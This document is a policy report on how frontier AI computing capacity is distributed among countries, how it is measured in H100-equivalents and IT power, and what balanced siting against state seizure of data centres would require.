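# Where frontier AI computing capacity sits, and what a balanced distribution between countries would require

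## What balanced siting means and how AI computing capacity is measured

Balanced siting is a distribution of the world's AI computing capacity in which no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the data centres on its own territory. It concerns how much capacity other states would have left if one state took over every AI data centre on its soil tomorrow. Until recently, companies chose sites mostly on commercial grounds, such as cheap power and quick permits. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the choice is becoming strategic.

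Seizure here means that a host state takes control of AI compute on its territory against the owners' will or in breach of an agreement. "AI compute" means the capacity of specialised AI chips, excluding ordinary servers. A seizure is decisive if the states opposed to it can then neither keep up with the seizing state nor catch up later. The share needed for a decisive seizure depends, among other things, on how much of the captured hardware will run and how fast the others can rebuild. A distribution can be balanced in this sense even if one country hosts several times as much AI compute as any other, provided the rest keep enough to respond.

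### The 1946 precedent

The idea of balanced siting comes from an early plan for controlling atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed to the US State Department that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run the world's dangerous atomic plants. They did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country where it stood, since a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". The Authority's charter would therefore require plants and stockpiles to be distributed so as to keep a strategic balance among nations. A government that seized the plants on its soil would clearly signal warlike intent, and other nations would still have similar plants within their own borders and could act against it, alone or together.

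The plan never took effect, and the situation with AI differs in some respects. Companies, not an international body, own most AI data centres. The consultants gave legal ownership no weight once a host had decided to act, so this difference matters less than the one in quantity. A nation that keeps one working set of atomic plants can still make bombs, though slowly. AI compute has no such obvious threshold, and halving it means smaller or slower training runs and fewer running copies of the finished model. Balancing AI data centres between countries therefore means balancing amounts of computing capacity, which requires a unit of measurement.

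### What AI data centres do

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. These computers run on specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Engineers pack the chips closely because those that share a task must exchange data fast. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. The rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a data centre without AI. Removing that heat requires liquid cooling inside the building and rows of chillers or cooling towers outside, which are plainly visible in satellite images. A large site is therefore hard for a state to hide, and it can't be moved quickly. But Brookings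 notes that a single GPU, such as Nvidia's H100, is portable enough to smuggle.

Training creates a model. Chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, required around 500 trillion trillion operations, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro some 400,000 years. The compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year.

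Inference means running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a step of a longer task. One answer takes little compute, but OpenAI serves about a billion people. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and about half for research and development, which includes training. So a state's compute limits both how capable a model its developers can train and how many copies of it they can run.

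Observers disagree about which use is growing faster. As Brookings reports, the International Energy Agency sees a decisive shift in AI's energy use from training to inference, while a 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear. For the question of seizure the dispute matters only moderately, since a government that held the building could put most of the chips to either use. (A site that its owner built only for inference may lack the fast links between chips that a very large training run needs.)

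Whether inference has to run near its users matters more directly for siting. Brookings treats inference as sensitive to delay, and training as far less tied to any location. Epoch AI's arithmetic suggests that the delay is trivial for language models, because a signal travels the 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a 1,000-word answer takes about ten seconds to generate. Self-driving cars and AI-driven games may be exceptions. But Epoch AI seems to be right about most of the capacity at issue, so distance from users gives no strong reason to build in one country over another, and electricity is a much tighter constraint.

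### H100-equivalents and IT power

Counting chips will not do as a measure, because a new chip does several times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e: the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit operation is a piece of arithmetic on numbers eight binary digits long, the format in which, as far as Epoch AI can tell, developers now carry out most leading training runs. Its formula is:

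H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's rating, which is half the figure on Nvidia's data sheet. The data sheet figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations and that most training does not use. Epoch AI therefore halves it, and does the same for other chips whose makers quote figures that assume sparsity.

The second unit is IT power, the electric power that the computing equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts:

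IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the processors, memory and other parts in the same server. The factor of 1.14 allows for the remaining computing equipment, such as storage and the network between servers. To estimate the power of the whole facility, including cooling and lighting, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about the site.

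Take 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, enough to fill about 139 of the racks described above. The specification in NVIDIA's *Grace Blackwell GB200* lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for a rack of 72, which is 10 × 10¹⁵ per chip, or 5 × 10¹⁵ without sparsity. Then:

10,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 25,300 H100e

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,833 watts of server power for each of these chips, so:

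10,000 × 1,833 W × 1.14 ≈ 20.9 MW of IT power

The facility as a whole would need between 25 and 29 MW. To reach the same 25,300 H100e with actual H100s, at 1,275 watts each, the owner would need nearly 37 MW of IT power. A megawatt thus carries about 1,200 H100e in one case and about 690 in the other. A country with older or less efficient chips will look stronger in a table of megawatts than in a table of compute. (Names cause trouble too. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200s, so a reader who takes one for the other is out by a factor of two.)

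Real sites are far larger. In March 2026 Epoch AI recorded two working buildings at Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas, with a peak of 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's rating gives about 254,700 H100e. The buildings had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of total power. Epoch AI's current entry for the campus lists about 1.02 million H100e and 824 MW of IT power.

Outsiders seldom know how many chips a building holds, so Epoch AI often estimates the number from the building's cooling equipment. Its researchers count cooling units and fans in satellite images, calculate how much heat these can remove, and derive the IT power from that. They then infer the likely type of chip from the owner and the opening date, and use it with the power figure to estimate the number of chips. They estimate that their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about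 80 per cent of the time. This is precise enough to distinguish a very large site from a medium-sized one, but not to rank two sites of similar size.

Even a perfect count in H100e would measure only the chips' rated performance. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which affect how much useful work a cluster does. It also suits training better than inference, which Epoch AI thinks is more likely to use lower-precision number formats. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Some of this cancels out in a comparison between countries, since every operator has idle machines. The unit is likely to mislead most when the countries being compared use different makes of chip.

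### Hosted, owned and used compute

When someone says that a country "has" a certain amount of AI compute, they may mean that it hosts, owns or uses that compute. A country's hosted share is the part of world AI compute located on its territory. Its owned share is the part whose chips belong to its companies or government, wherever they are. Its used compute is what its developers run their work on, much of it rented.

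Computing capacity can be credited to the country that hosts it, owns it or uses it. All three measures credit the Abilene site to the United States, because it is in Texas, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and both companies are American. But if an American cloud company built a cluster in Norway and rented it to a French developer, the cluster would count toward Norway by hosting, the United States by ownership and France by use.

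The amount of computing capacity a company uses can differ greatly from the amount it owns. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, but the company owned very little of that hardware. In its ownership data, Epoch AI assigns rented compute to the cloud company that provides it and groups owners by where they have their headquarters, which may not be where the chips are. The location of the chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that customers can reach many of the largest systems remotely through cloud services.

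Assigning a data centre to one country is also difficult in law, because several governments can have valid claims to jurisdiction over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines which governments could claim authority over 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it also has jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, including those that operate data centres. The paper criticises earlier maps of AI infrastructure for treating the country where a data centre is located as the country that controls it.

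That criticism is fair in ordinary times. A government that wants records from a data centre abroad, or wants a customer there cut off, can often achieve this by pressuring the company that runs it. But Richardson and colleagues also say that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. If the host country seizes the data centre, the owner's home government still has a good legal case but loses most of these means of control, because the host's police and soldiers hold the site.

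A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and country A hosts 60. Companies from A own 80 units, which are all 60 at home and another 20 abroad. If A seizes the compute it hosts, it holds 60 units and other countries hold 40, because the governments hosting the 20 units abroad can seize those in response. Counting by ownership would have given a balance of 80 to 20. Foreign ownership of compute in A would not have protected anyone either. If companies from other countries had owned half of the 60 units, they would have lost those 30. In general, a state that hosts a share *h* of the world's compute ends up with *h* against 1 − *h* after a seizure. The remaining share can be counted together only if the other states act as a bloc, meaning that they respond to the seizure as a group.

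*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) applied the same reasoning to American fears about the transition. Under its plan, the United States would eventually give up legal ownership of its atomic plants. The report pointed out that these plants would still be in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down.

Ownership and use still matter. An owner may be able to disable its chips remotely, or withhold the software updates, spare parts and skilled staff that keep them running, so a host that seizes 60 units may be able to run fewer. A developer who rents abroad loses access on the day of the seizure, though it keeps any model whose weights it has stored elsewhere. A host can also gain a lot without seizing anything. Brookings points to laws that let governments compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations,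 and to the leverage that comes from hosting something its owners cannot afford to move. These factors change what a given hosted share is worth, but the hosted share is still the place to start. Until recently, it was hard to find. As of early 2026, Epoch AI's ownership data did not show which countries the chips were in. In October it introduced a separate database, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where the chips have gone.

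## Where AI computing capacity stands in late 2026

About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, about a tenth is in China, and roughly a sixth is in all other countries combined. These shares are outside estimates, because companies often don't disclose where their chips are.

Researchers have made those estimates by collecting public reports of individual clusters, tracing chips through trade records, and measuring data centres in satellite images. Epoch AI has done all three. Many of the figures that banks and newspapers print come originally from one of its datasets, so two published figures that agree may have the same source.

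### Lists of known clusters

A cluster is a set of AI chips that work together at one site. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 500 clusters and supercomputers, assembled from public reports. In May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the total performance in the database and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

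A list like this includes only clusters that someone has described publicly. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the database's Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. But the list could still overstate China's share, because it misses American clusters too. If Epoch AI's researchers had found half of the American capacity, a third of the Chinese and half of everyone else's, China's true share would be about 21 per cent. If they had found a third of the American capacity and half of the rest, including China's, it would be about 11 per cent. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so the true share could be above or below 15 per cent.

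MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, gives the United States 75 per cent, China 15 per cent, the European Union less than 5 per cent and everyone else 5 per cent. It labels these as estimates for 2025–26 and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The American and Chinese figures exactly match the May 2025 shares, so the bank has probably reprinted them.

*Compute Power by Geography*, an unsigned web page from Visuals for Humans, recalculated the shares using the 482 existing clusters in the database that have a confirmed location and performance. Measured in 16-bit operations, the United States had 77.6 per cent and China had 10.8 per cent. The page may have used a later version of the database. It deserves little weight by itself, but it suggests that China's share of this one database can change by four percentage points depending on the version and the choice of entries.

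### Tracing chips through trade records

Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate is based on the AI Chip Imports explorer, Epoch AI's October 2026 database of customs and production records, so it doesn't require information about individual sites.

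The method works because almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, where a factory mounts the finished silicon and connects it to memory (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, Yam News). Customs officers record the chips when they leave Taiwan for places like Texas or Johor, including those bound for small clusters that no journalist has noticed.

The United States reportedly took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, so its lead was still growing. China reportedly has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but 10 per cent of the compute, so its average chip must be about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Chinese buyers depend on weaker chips, partly because of US export controls.

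Trade records have their own weakness, which is that they show where a chip crossed a border and not where it is running a year later. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two sides of one trade route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Anyone who relied on the Malaysian records would leave more than $3 billion of servers in the wrong country. (The Chinese records did catch them, so an estimate that uses both sides probably picks up some of the smuggled chips.)

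The trade records put 18 per cent of compute outside the United States and China, compared with about 10 per cent in the May 2025 cluster list. One likely reason is that small and medium-sized sites in smaller countries attract less press than large American campuses. The trade figure is the better guide here, since it doesn't depend on publicity. The gap matters more for balanced siting than the few points of disagreement over the American share, because the compute in third countries is what they would have left if the United States or China seized everything on its own soil.

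### Measuring data centres from above

Epoch AI's third dataset, a survey of individual sites, covers 99 data centres with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

The researchers usually learn about a site from a news story, a company statement or a permit, and then search satellite images for it. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation often sits inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables showing.

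The researchers can convert cooling capacity into IT power because nearly all the electricity that a computer draws turns into heat:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The researchers estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They fitted this model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They divide by "cooling overhead" to exclude heat from power supplies and lighting.

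A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first step. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The building's permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of it.

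Estimates based on cooling equipment can also be badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, so the model does not apply to them.

The researchers estimate the number of chips from a site's power by running the earlier formula for IT power in reverse. The hard part is knowing which chip the site uses. If no document names it, they look at what the owner had recently bought and allow three months between sale and operation. For example, they assume that a Google site that opened in early 2026 uses a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips.

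Misidentifying a data center's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than an error in its estimated IT power. With Nvidia B200s, 100 MW of IT power supports about 48,000 chips, or 121,000 H100e. With the mix of Huawei chips that Epoch AI assumes for a large Chinese site, the same 100 MW supports less than 48,000 H100e. These capacities differ by a factor of 2.5, while estimates of IT power are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4. The risk of misidentifying chips is greatest in China, where owners run Huawei chips, Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market and smuggled Nvidia chips.

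Epoch AI's survey covers mostly American sites and isn't a reliable measure of each country's share of computing capacity. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its coverage, but it depends on permits, which many countries don't publish. The survey also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and many below 100 MW. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had only three of the top 60 sites, but that count partly reflects what researchers were able to find.

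The survey confirms that the American totals correspond to real buildings. The five largest sites by compute are all in the United States: Colossus 2 in Memphis, Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle (which Amazon built for Anthropic), Meta's Prometheus, and Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta. Together they hold about 4.85 million H100e, probably about as much as all of China.

### Colossus 2 and Horinger

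Colossus 2 in the United States, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW of IT power. One of the largest known sites in China, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, belongs to Huawei, the country's biggest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the site at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW.

Horinger has about 5.5 per cent of Colossus 2's compute but nearly 14 per cent of its power. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 480 at Horinger.

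*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a slightly different ratio, with Horinger at roughly 7 per cent of Colossus 2. With 81,000 H100e at Horinger, that ratio implies about 1.16 million H100e at Colossus 2, so it seems to use a figure from before that site expanded.

Horinger's first AI building began operating in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. A second building brought the site to 41,000 in May 2026, and a third brought it to 81,000 in August. The site's capacity has doubled about every seven months, the same pace at which the record for the world's largest site has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI dated the first building's opening partly from the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images.

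The next steps look slower. Epoch AI expects 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when Horinger would have 351 MW. If the record went on doubling every seven months until then, the largest site in the world would have almost 6 million H100e, about forty times as much as Horinger. (The Horinger estimates assume that servers fill about 76 per cent of the rack space, the occupancy reported for the district. They would be about a third higher if the racks were full.)

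If China hosts a tenth of the world's compute, Horinger, one of its largest known sites, accounts for less than 2 per cent of the national total, whereas Colossus 2 accounts for about 4 per cent of the American total. Either Chinese compute is spread over many smaller sites, or some large ones have gone unnoticed. Both are plausible, and in either case satellite surveys will find a smaller share of China's compute than of America's.

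### Why estimates for China run from 5 to 15 per cent

Estimates of China's share of AI computing capacity differ mostly because they count different things, and figures for the end of 2025 show how much this alone can change the result.

The lowest estimate comes from counting owners and leaving out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits China with the chips that chip designers seem to have sold to companies based there, such as Huawei's Ascend chips and the weaker models that Nvidia made to comply with export controls. On this measure China had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The world's stock was then about 22 million, so the Chinese share was about 5.5 per cent. (Both totals follow from ratios in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which equates about 300,000 H100e with a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply, and 660,000 with 3 per cent of the world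 stock.)

A count of what stands in China has to include the smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding them gives:

- with 290,000 smuggled, 1.49 million ÷ 22 million ≈ 7 per cent
- with 660,000 smuggled, 1.86 million ÷ 22 million ≈ 8.5 per cent
- with 1.6 million smuggled, 2.8 million ÷ 22 million ≈ 13 per cent

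Smuggling alone can therefore account for most of the range. In the highest case, more than half of the AI compute in China would have arrived illegally.

The researchers estimated smuggling in two ways, from the chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the chips reaching buyers in China. For the first estimate, they added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of this total, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving chips that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported and that appear to be missing from its data centres. After allowing for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling, the researchers reached a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

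At the buyers' end they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips that each might sell. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, and in most periods between about 200 and 12,000 chips per dealer per year. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100e. They averaged the two distributions, with more weight on the supply end. (The combined median of 660,000 still lies nearer the higher figure, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them pulls the middle upwards.)

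Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that the authorities and the press have uncovered. The researchers assume it is between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, a figure they took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no strong reason to think that chip smuggling resembles either.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025 by extending an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's model of Chinese dealers follows that same estimate. Fully documented cases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It covered only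 six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Measuring capacity in power rather than H100e raises China's share, whereas counting by ownership lowers it. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, while the five largest American sites average about 1,100. If all of China matched Horinger and the rest of the world matched the American sites, a Chinese share of 10 per cent of world H100e would correspond to about 20 per cent of the world's AI power capacity. The true figure is probably lower, because China also has efficient Nvidia chips and other countries still run many old chips.

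Spending would be an even more misleading measure of computing capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, China spent almost $18 billion on the H20, one of Nvidia's export-compliant models, and obtained only about 220,000 H100e. That is over $80,000 per H100e, compared with about $18,000 for the smuggled Supermicro servers.

Rated operations may also not reflect the real performance of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives this caveat when reporting that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of compute on paper.

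The ownership figures are based on a database of chip sales that covers five designers. Huawei is the only Chinese one, so the figures leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers and slightly understate China's capacity. But they also include any clusters that Chinese companies own abroad, for instance in Malaysia, and so overstate the capacity located in China.

Legal imports could soon raise China's share. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the US government approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". If all the chips arrived and each matched an H100, they would add nearly two percentage points to China's share of today's world total.

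For questions about seizure, the right measure of China's share counts all chips located in the country, including smuggled ones, in H100e. The trade-record estimate of about 10 per cent comes closest to this. The end-of-2025 calculation gives 8.5 per cent with the median smuggling estimate, a small difference given the errors in both figures. The 15 per cent from the cluster list is older and based on less complete coverage, but the true share could approach it if smuggling is heavy.

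### The Gulf, Malaysia, Europe, Japan and India

Some widely shared rankings put the United Arab Emirates second in the world for AI compute, far ahead of China, almost certainly because they count planned sites. Epoch AI's cluster database lists a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with 20 million H100e, nearly as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025, but the entry is marked "Planned" and dated 2030.

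Adding up the large planned entries for each country gives about 22.5 million H100e for the Emirates, 7 million for Saudi Arabia, 5 million for South Korea, 2.4 million for France and 1.1 million for India. All but the last exceed what China had in operation at the end of 2025. But the ranking is worthless as a description of the present, and it isn't reliable as a forecast either:

- The Abu Dhabi figure is a very rough estimate from the stated power and completion year. It works out at 4,000 H100e per megawatt, more than three times the density of Colossus 2, so it assumes chips that are still to come. At Colossus 2's density, 5 GW would carry about 6 million H100e.
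- The entries overlap. The database lists a 1 GW phase of the same Abu Dhabi campus separately, with 2.5 million H100e, and a simple sum counts it twice.
- Chinese plans are mostly unknown. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because there was so little information. A ranking that adds planned sites therefore credits the Gulf with its ambitions and China only with what it has built.

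Evidence on compute that is already running is much weaker for other individual countries than for the United States and China. MUFG's figure of less than 5 per cent for the European Union is probably the best available, though it seems to describe 2025. The same breakdown leaves 5 per cent for all countries outside the United States, China and the EU. These include Japan, India, Malaysia, the Gulf states, Britain and South Korea, so none of them can have had more than a few per cent of the clusters on the list. The trade records give a higher total of 18 per cent for all countries other than the United States and China. If the EU figure is right, at least 13 per cent is in countries outside the EU.

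Malaysia seems likely to hold between 1 and 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them when it checked the company's data centres, which Epoch AI places in Malaysia. If those 86,000 were of the same types as the missing chips, they came to about 190,000 H100e, or nearly 1 per cent of the world stock at the time. Epoch AI's site survey also lists two large facilities in and near Johor Bahru that belong to another company, DayOne. Some of the chips Malaysia imported have since gone to China. At the price of the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion gap in the trade records would correspond to about 180,000 H100e, almost as much as the chips Nvidia found at Megaspeed.

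India and the Gulf are further from having large shares than the announcements suggest. The cluster database gives an expected date of 2027 for the 1 GW data centre that Reliance Industries plans at Jamnagar, in western India, and 2028 for the first 300 MW of the Neom campus in Saudi Arabia. Japan's share was marginal in May 2025, and no large Japanese project stands out among the planned sites.

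### The world total and the working shares

World AI compute has been growing so quickly that any total needs a date. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It has slowed since. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth of total capacity over the past year at 2.6 times. (Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year, because newer chips have better memory and faster connections, which H100e leaves out.)

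With computing capacity growing 2.6 times a year, chips delivered in the past twelve months make up more than 60 per cent of the total. The distribution between countries therefore depends mainly on very recent decisions, and could be quite different in two years if new chips went elsewhere.

There are three ways to reach a total for early December 2026:

- The stock was about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Eleven months of growth at 2.6 times a year brings it to about 53 million.
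- Liang reported that the sites in Epoch AI's survey in July 2026 represented about 12 million H100e and 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. This implies a world total of 44 million in July and about 63 million now. It may be too high, because the 12 million seems to include sites still under construction.
- The 99 sites now in the survey have 15.7 GW. At the average density of the five largest, that is about 17 million H100e, and if this is 46 per cent of the world, the total is about 37 million. The survey's wide interval for its coverage allows anything from 22 to 57 million.

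The estimates disagree partly because Epoch AI's sales database counts chips on delivery, while the survey counts only those in operation. If chips start running one quarter after delivery, 37 million H100e in operation would correspond to about 47 million delivered. A reasonable working total is 50 million H100e delivered. Epoch AI's sales estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the true figure is probably between 35 and 75 million. For comparison, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than all the compute in China at the end of 2025.

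The American share is now about 74 per cent if the 72 per cent in the trade records describes the stock in mid-2026 and the United States has continued to take 78 per cent of new compute since then. With China at 10 per cent, all other countries hold the remaining 16 per cent. The ranges in the table are judgements that cover the results of the different methods, not statistical intervals.

| Where the chips stand, early December 2026 | Working share | Range | H100e, if the world total is 50 million | Main evidence |
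|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74% | 70–78% | 37 million | Trade records to mid-2026, carried forward |
| China | 10% | 5–15% | 5 million | Trade records to mid-2026; smuggling estimate to end of 2025 |
| All other countries | 16% | 10–20% | 8 million | Remainder |
| – European Union | no firm figure | under 5% | under 2.5 million | Bank chart, probably from 2025 data |
| – Malaysia | 2% | 1–3% | 1 million | One company's chips at end of 2025, plus other known sites |
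| – Gulf states, Japan, India | no firm figure | a few per cent each at most | under 2 million each | Cluster list of May 2025; most large Gulf and Indian sites still planned |
| World | 100% | | 50 million (35–75 million) | Chip sales and growth to late 2026 |

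## The case for keeping most capacity in the United States

The United States hosts about seven times as much AI compute as China, and many American analysts and AI companies want to keep or widen that gap. They believe the lead itself is the safeguard because it keeps a rival from reaching the most powerful AI first and gives the leading country time to be careful.

### How a lead is supposed to protect

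Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes this case in *2028* (2026). It competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it recommends. *2028* argues that the political system in which advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for its use. Repressive governments have so far needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could remove that need. A government that controlled a new model could also put it to military use within weeks. Anthropic therefore wants elected governments to have advanced AI first. It sees chips as the best way to achieve this, because China has skilled researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy but too little compute.

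A separate argument is that a larger American lead would leave more time for caution. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then not match a dangerous new American model from 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use that time to set rules. Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best while the United States is far ahead.

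In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, McGuire makes a narrower case. McGuire thinks computing power is the only American advantage, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The article responds to the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so such a sale would add computing capacity equal to more than half of what China hosts today.

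A rough calculation suggests that a sevenfold lead in chips could be worth 12 to 24 months. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites research showing that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. A developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would need 2.8 halvings, or about 22 months, to match what the leader can do now. If its own compute also grew 2.6 times a year, the worldwide rate, it would need about 12 months. (This assumes that the follower learns of better methods as they appear, and that both sides put the same share of their chips into training.)

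Anthropic says the actual gap is "at least several months". It attributes the difference to smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If that is right, a lead in chips protects only as well as the controls around it work, and keeping the data centres in the United States does nothing to stop distillation.

The argument about caution is also incomplete. American developers compete with each other, and a two-year lead over China would not relieve that pressure. The lead could let the US government slow all of them at once without fearing that China would overtake them, but this would help only if the government chose to do it.

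### Exports to friendly countries

A lead over China does not require the chips to be in the United States. If Britain and Australia hosted 20 of the 74 percentage points of frontier capacity now in the United States, the United States and its allies together would be just as far ahead. Anthropic, McGuire and Egan all want China well behind, but they have different priorities for friendly states.

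McGuire is mainly concerned about who builds the data centres in third countries. American cloud companies dominate that market, and McGuire warns that H200 sales would let Chinese companies compete in it for the first time. Anthropic wants the US government to promote exports of American hardware and models, so that customers abroad don't come to depend on Chinese ones. It also wants to stop Chinese companies from training their models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

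Egan argues that the United States and its closest allies should keep frontier training, meaning the training of the most advanced models, while other partners should get enough compute for less demanding work. Egan names Australia and the United Kingdom as places for frontier work, partly because power shortages and slow permits could delay construction in the United States. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could keep building with American help if safeguards prevented them from overtaking the United States. Egan's proposal is therefore compatible with the United States hosting a much smaller share of capacity than it does today.

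### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set the distribution of AI computing capacity by regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule controlled where buyers could install advanced chips as well as who could buy them.

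An American cloud company could get a single authorisation to build data centres around most of the world if it accepted three limits. The text published by BIS states them as shares of all the AI computing power that the company and its affiliates owned:

- at least 50 per cent had to stay in the United States
- no more than 25 per cent could be outside the United States and 18 close allies
- no more than 7 per cent could be in any one country outside that group

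A company with 1 million H100e would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in countries outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries.

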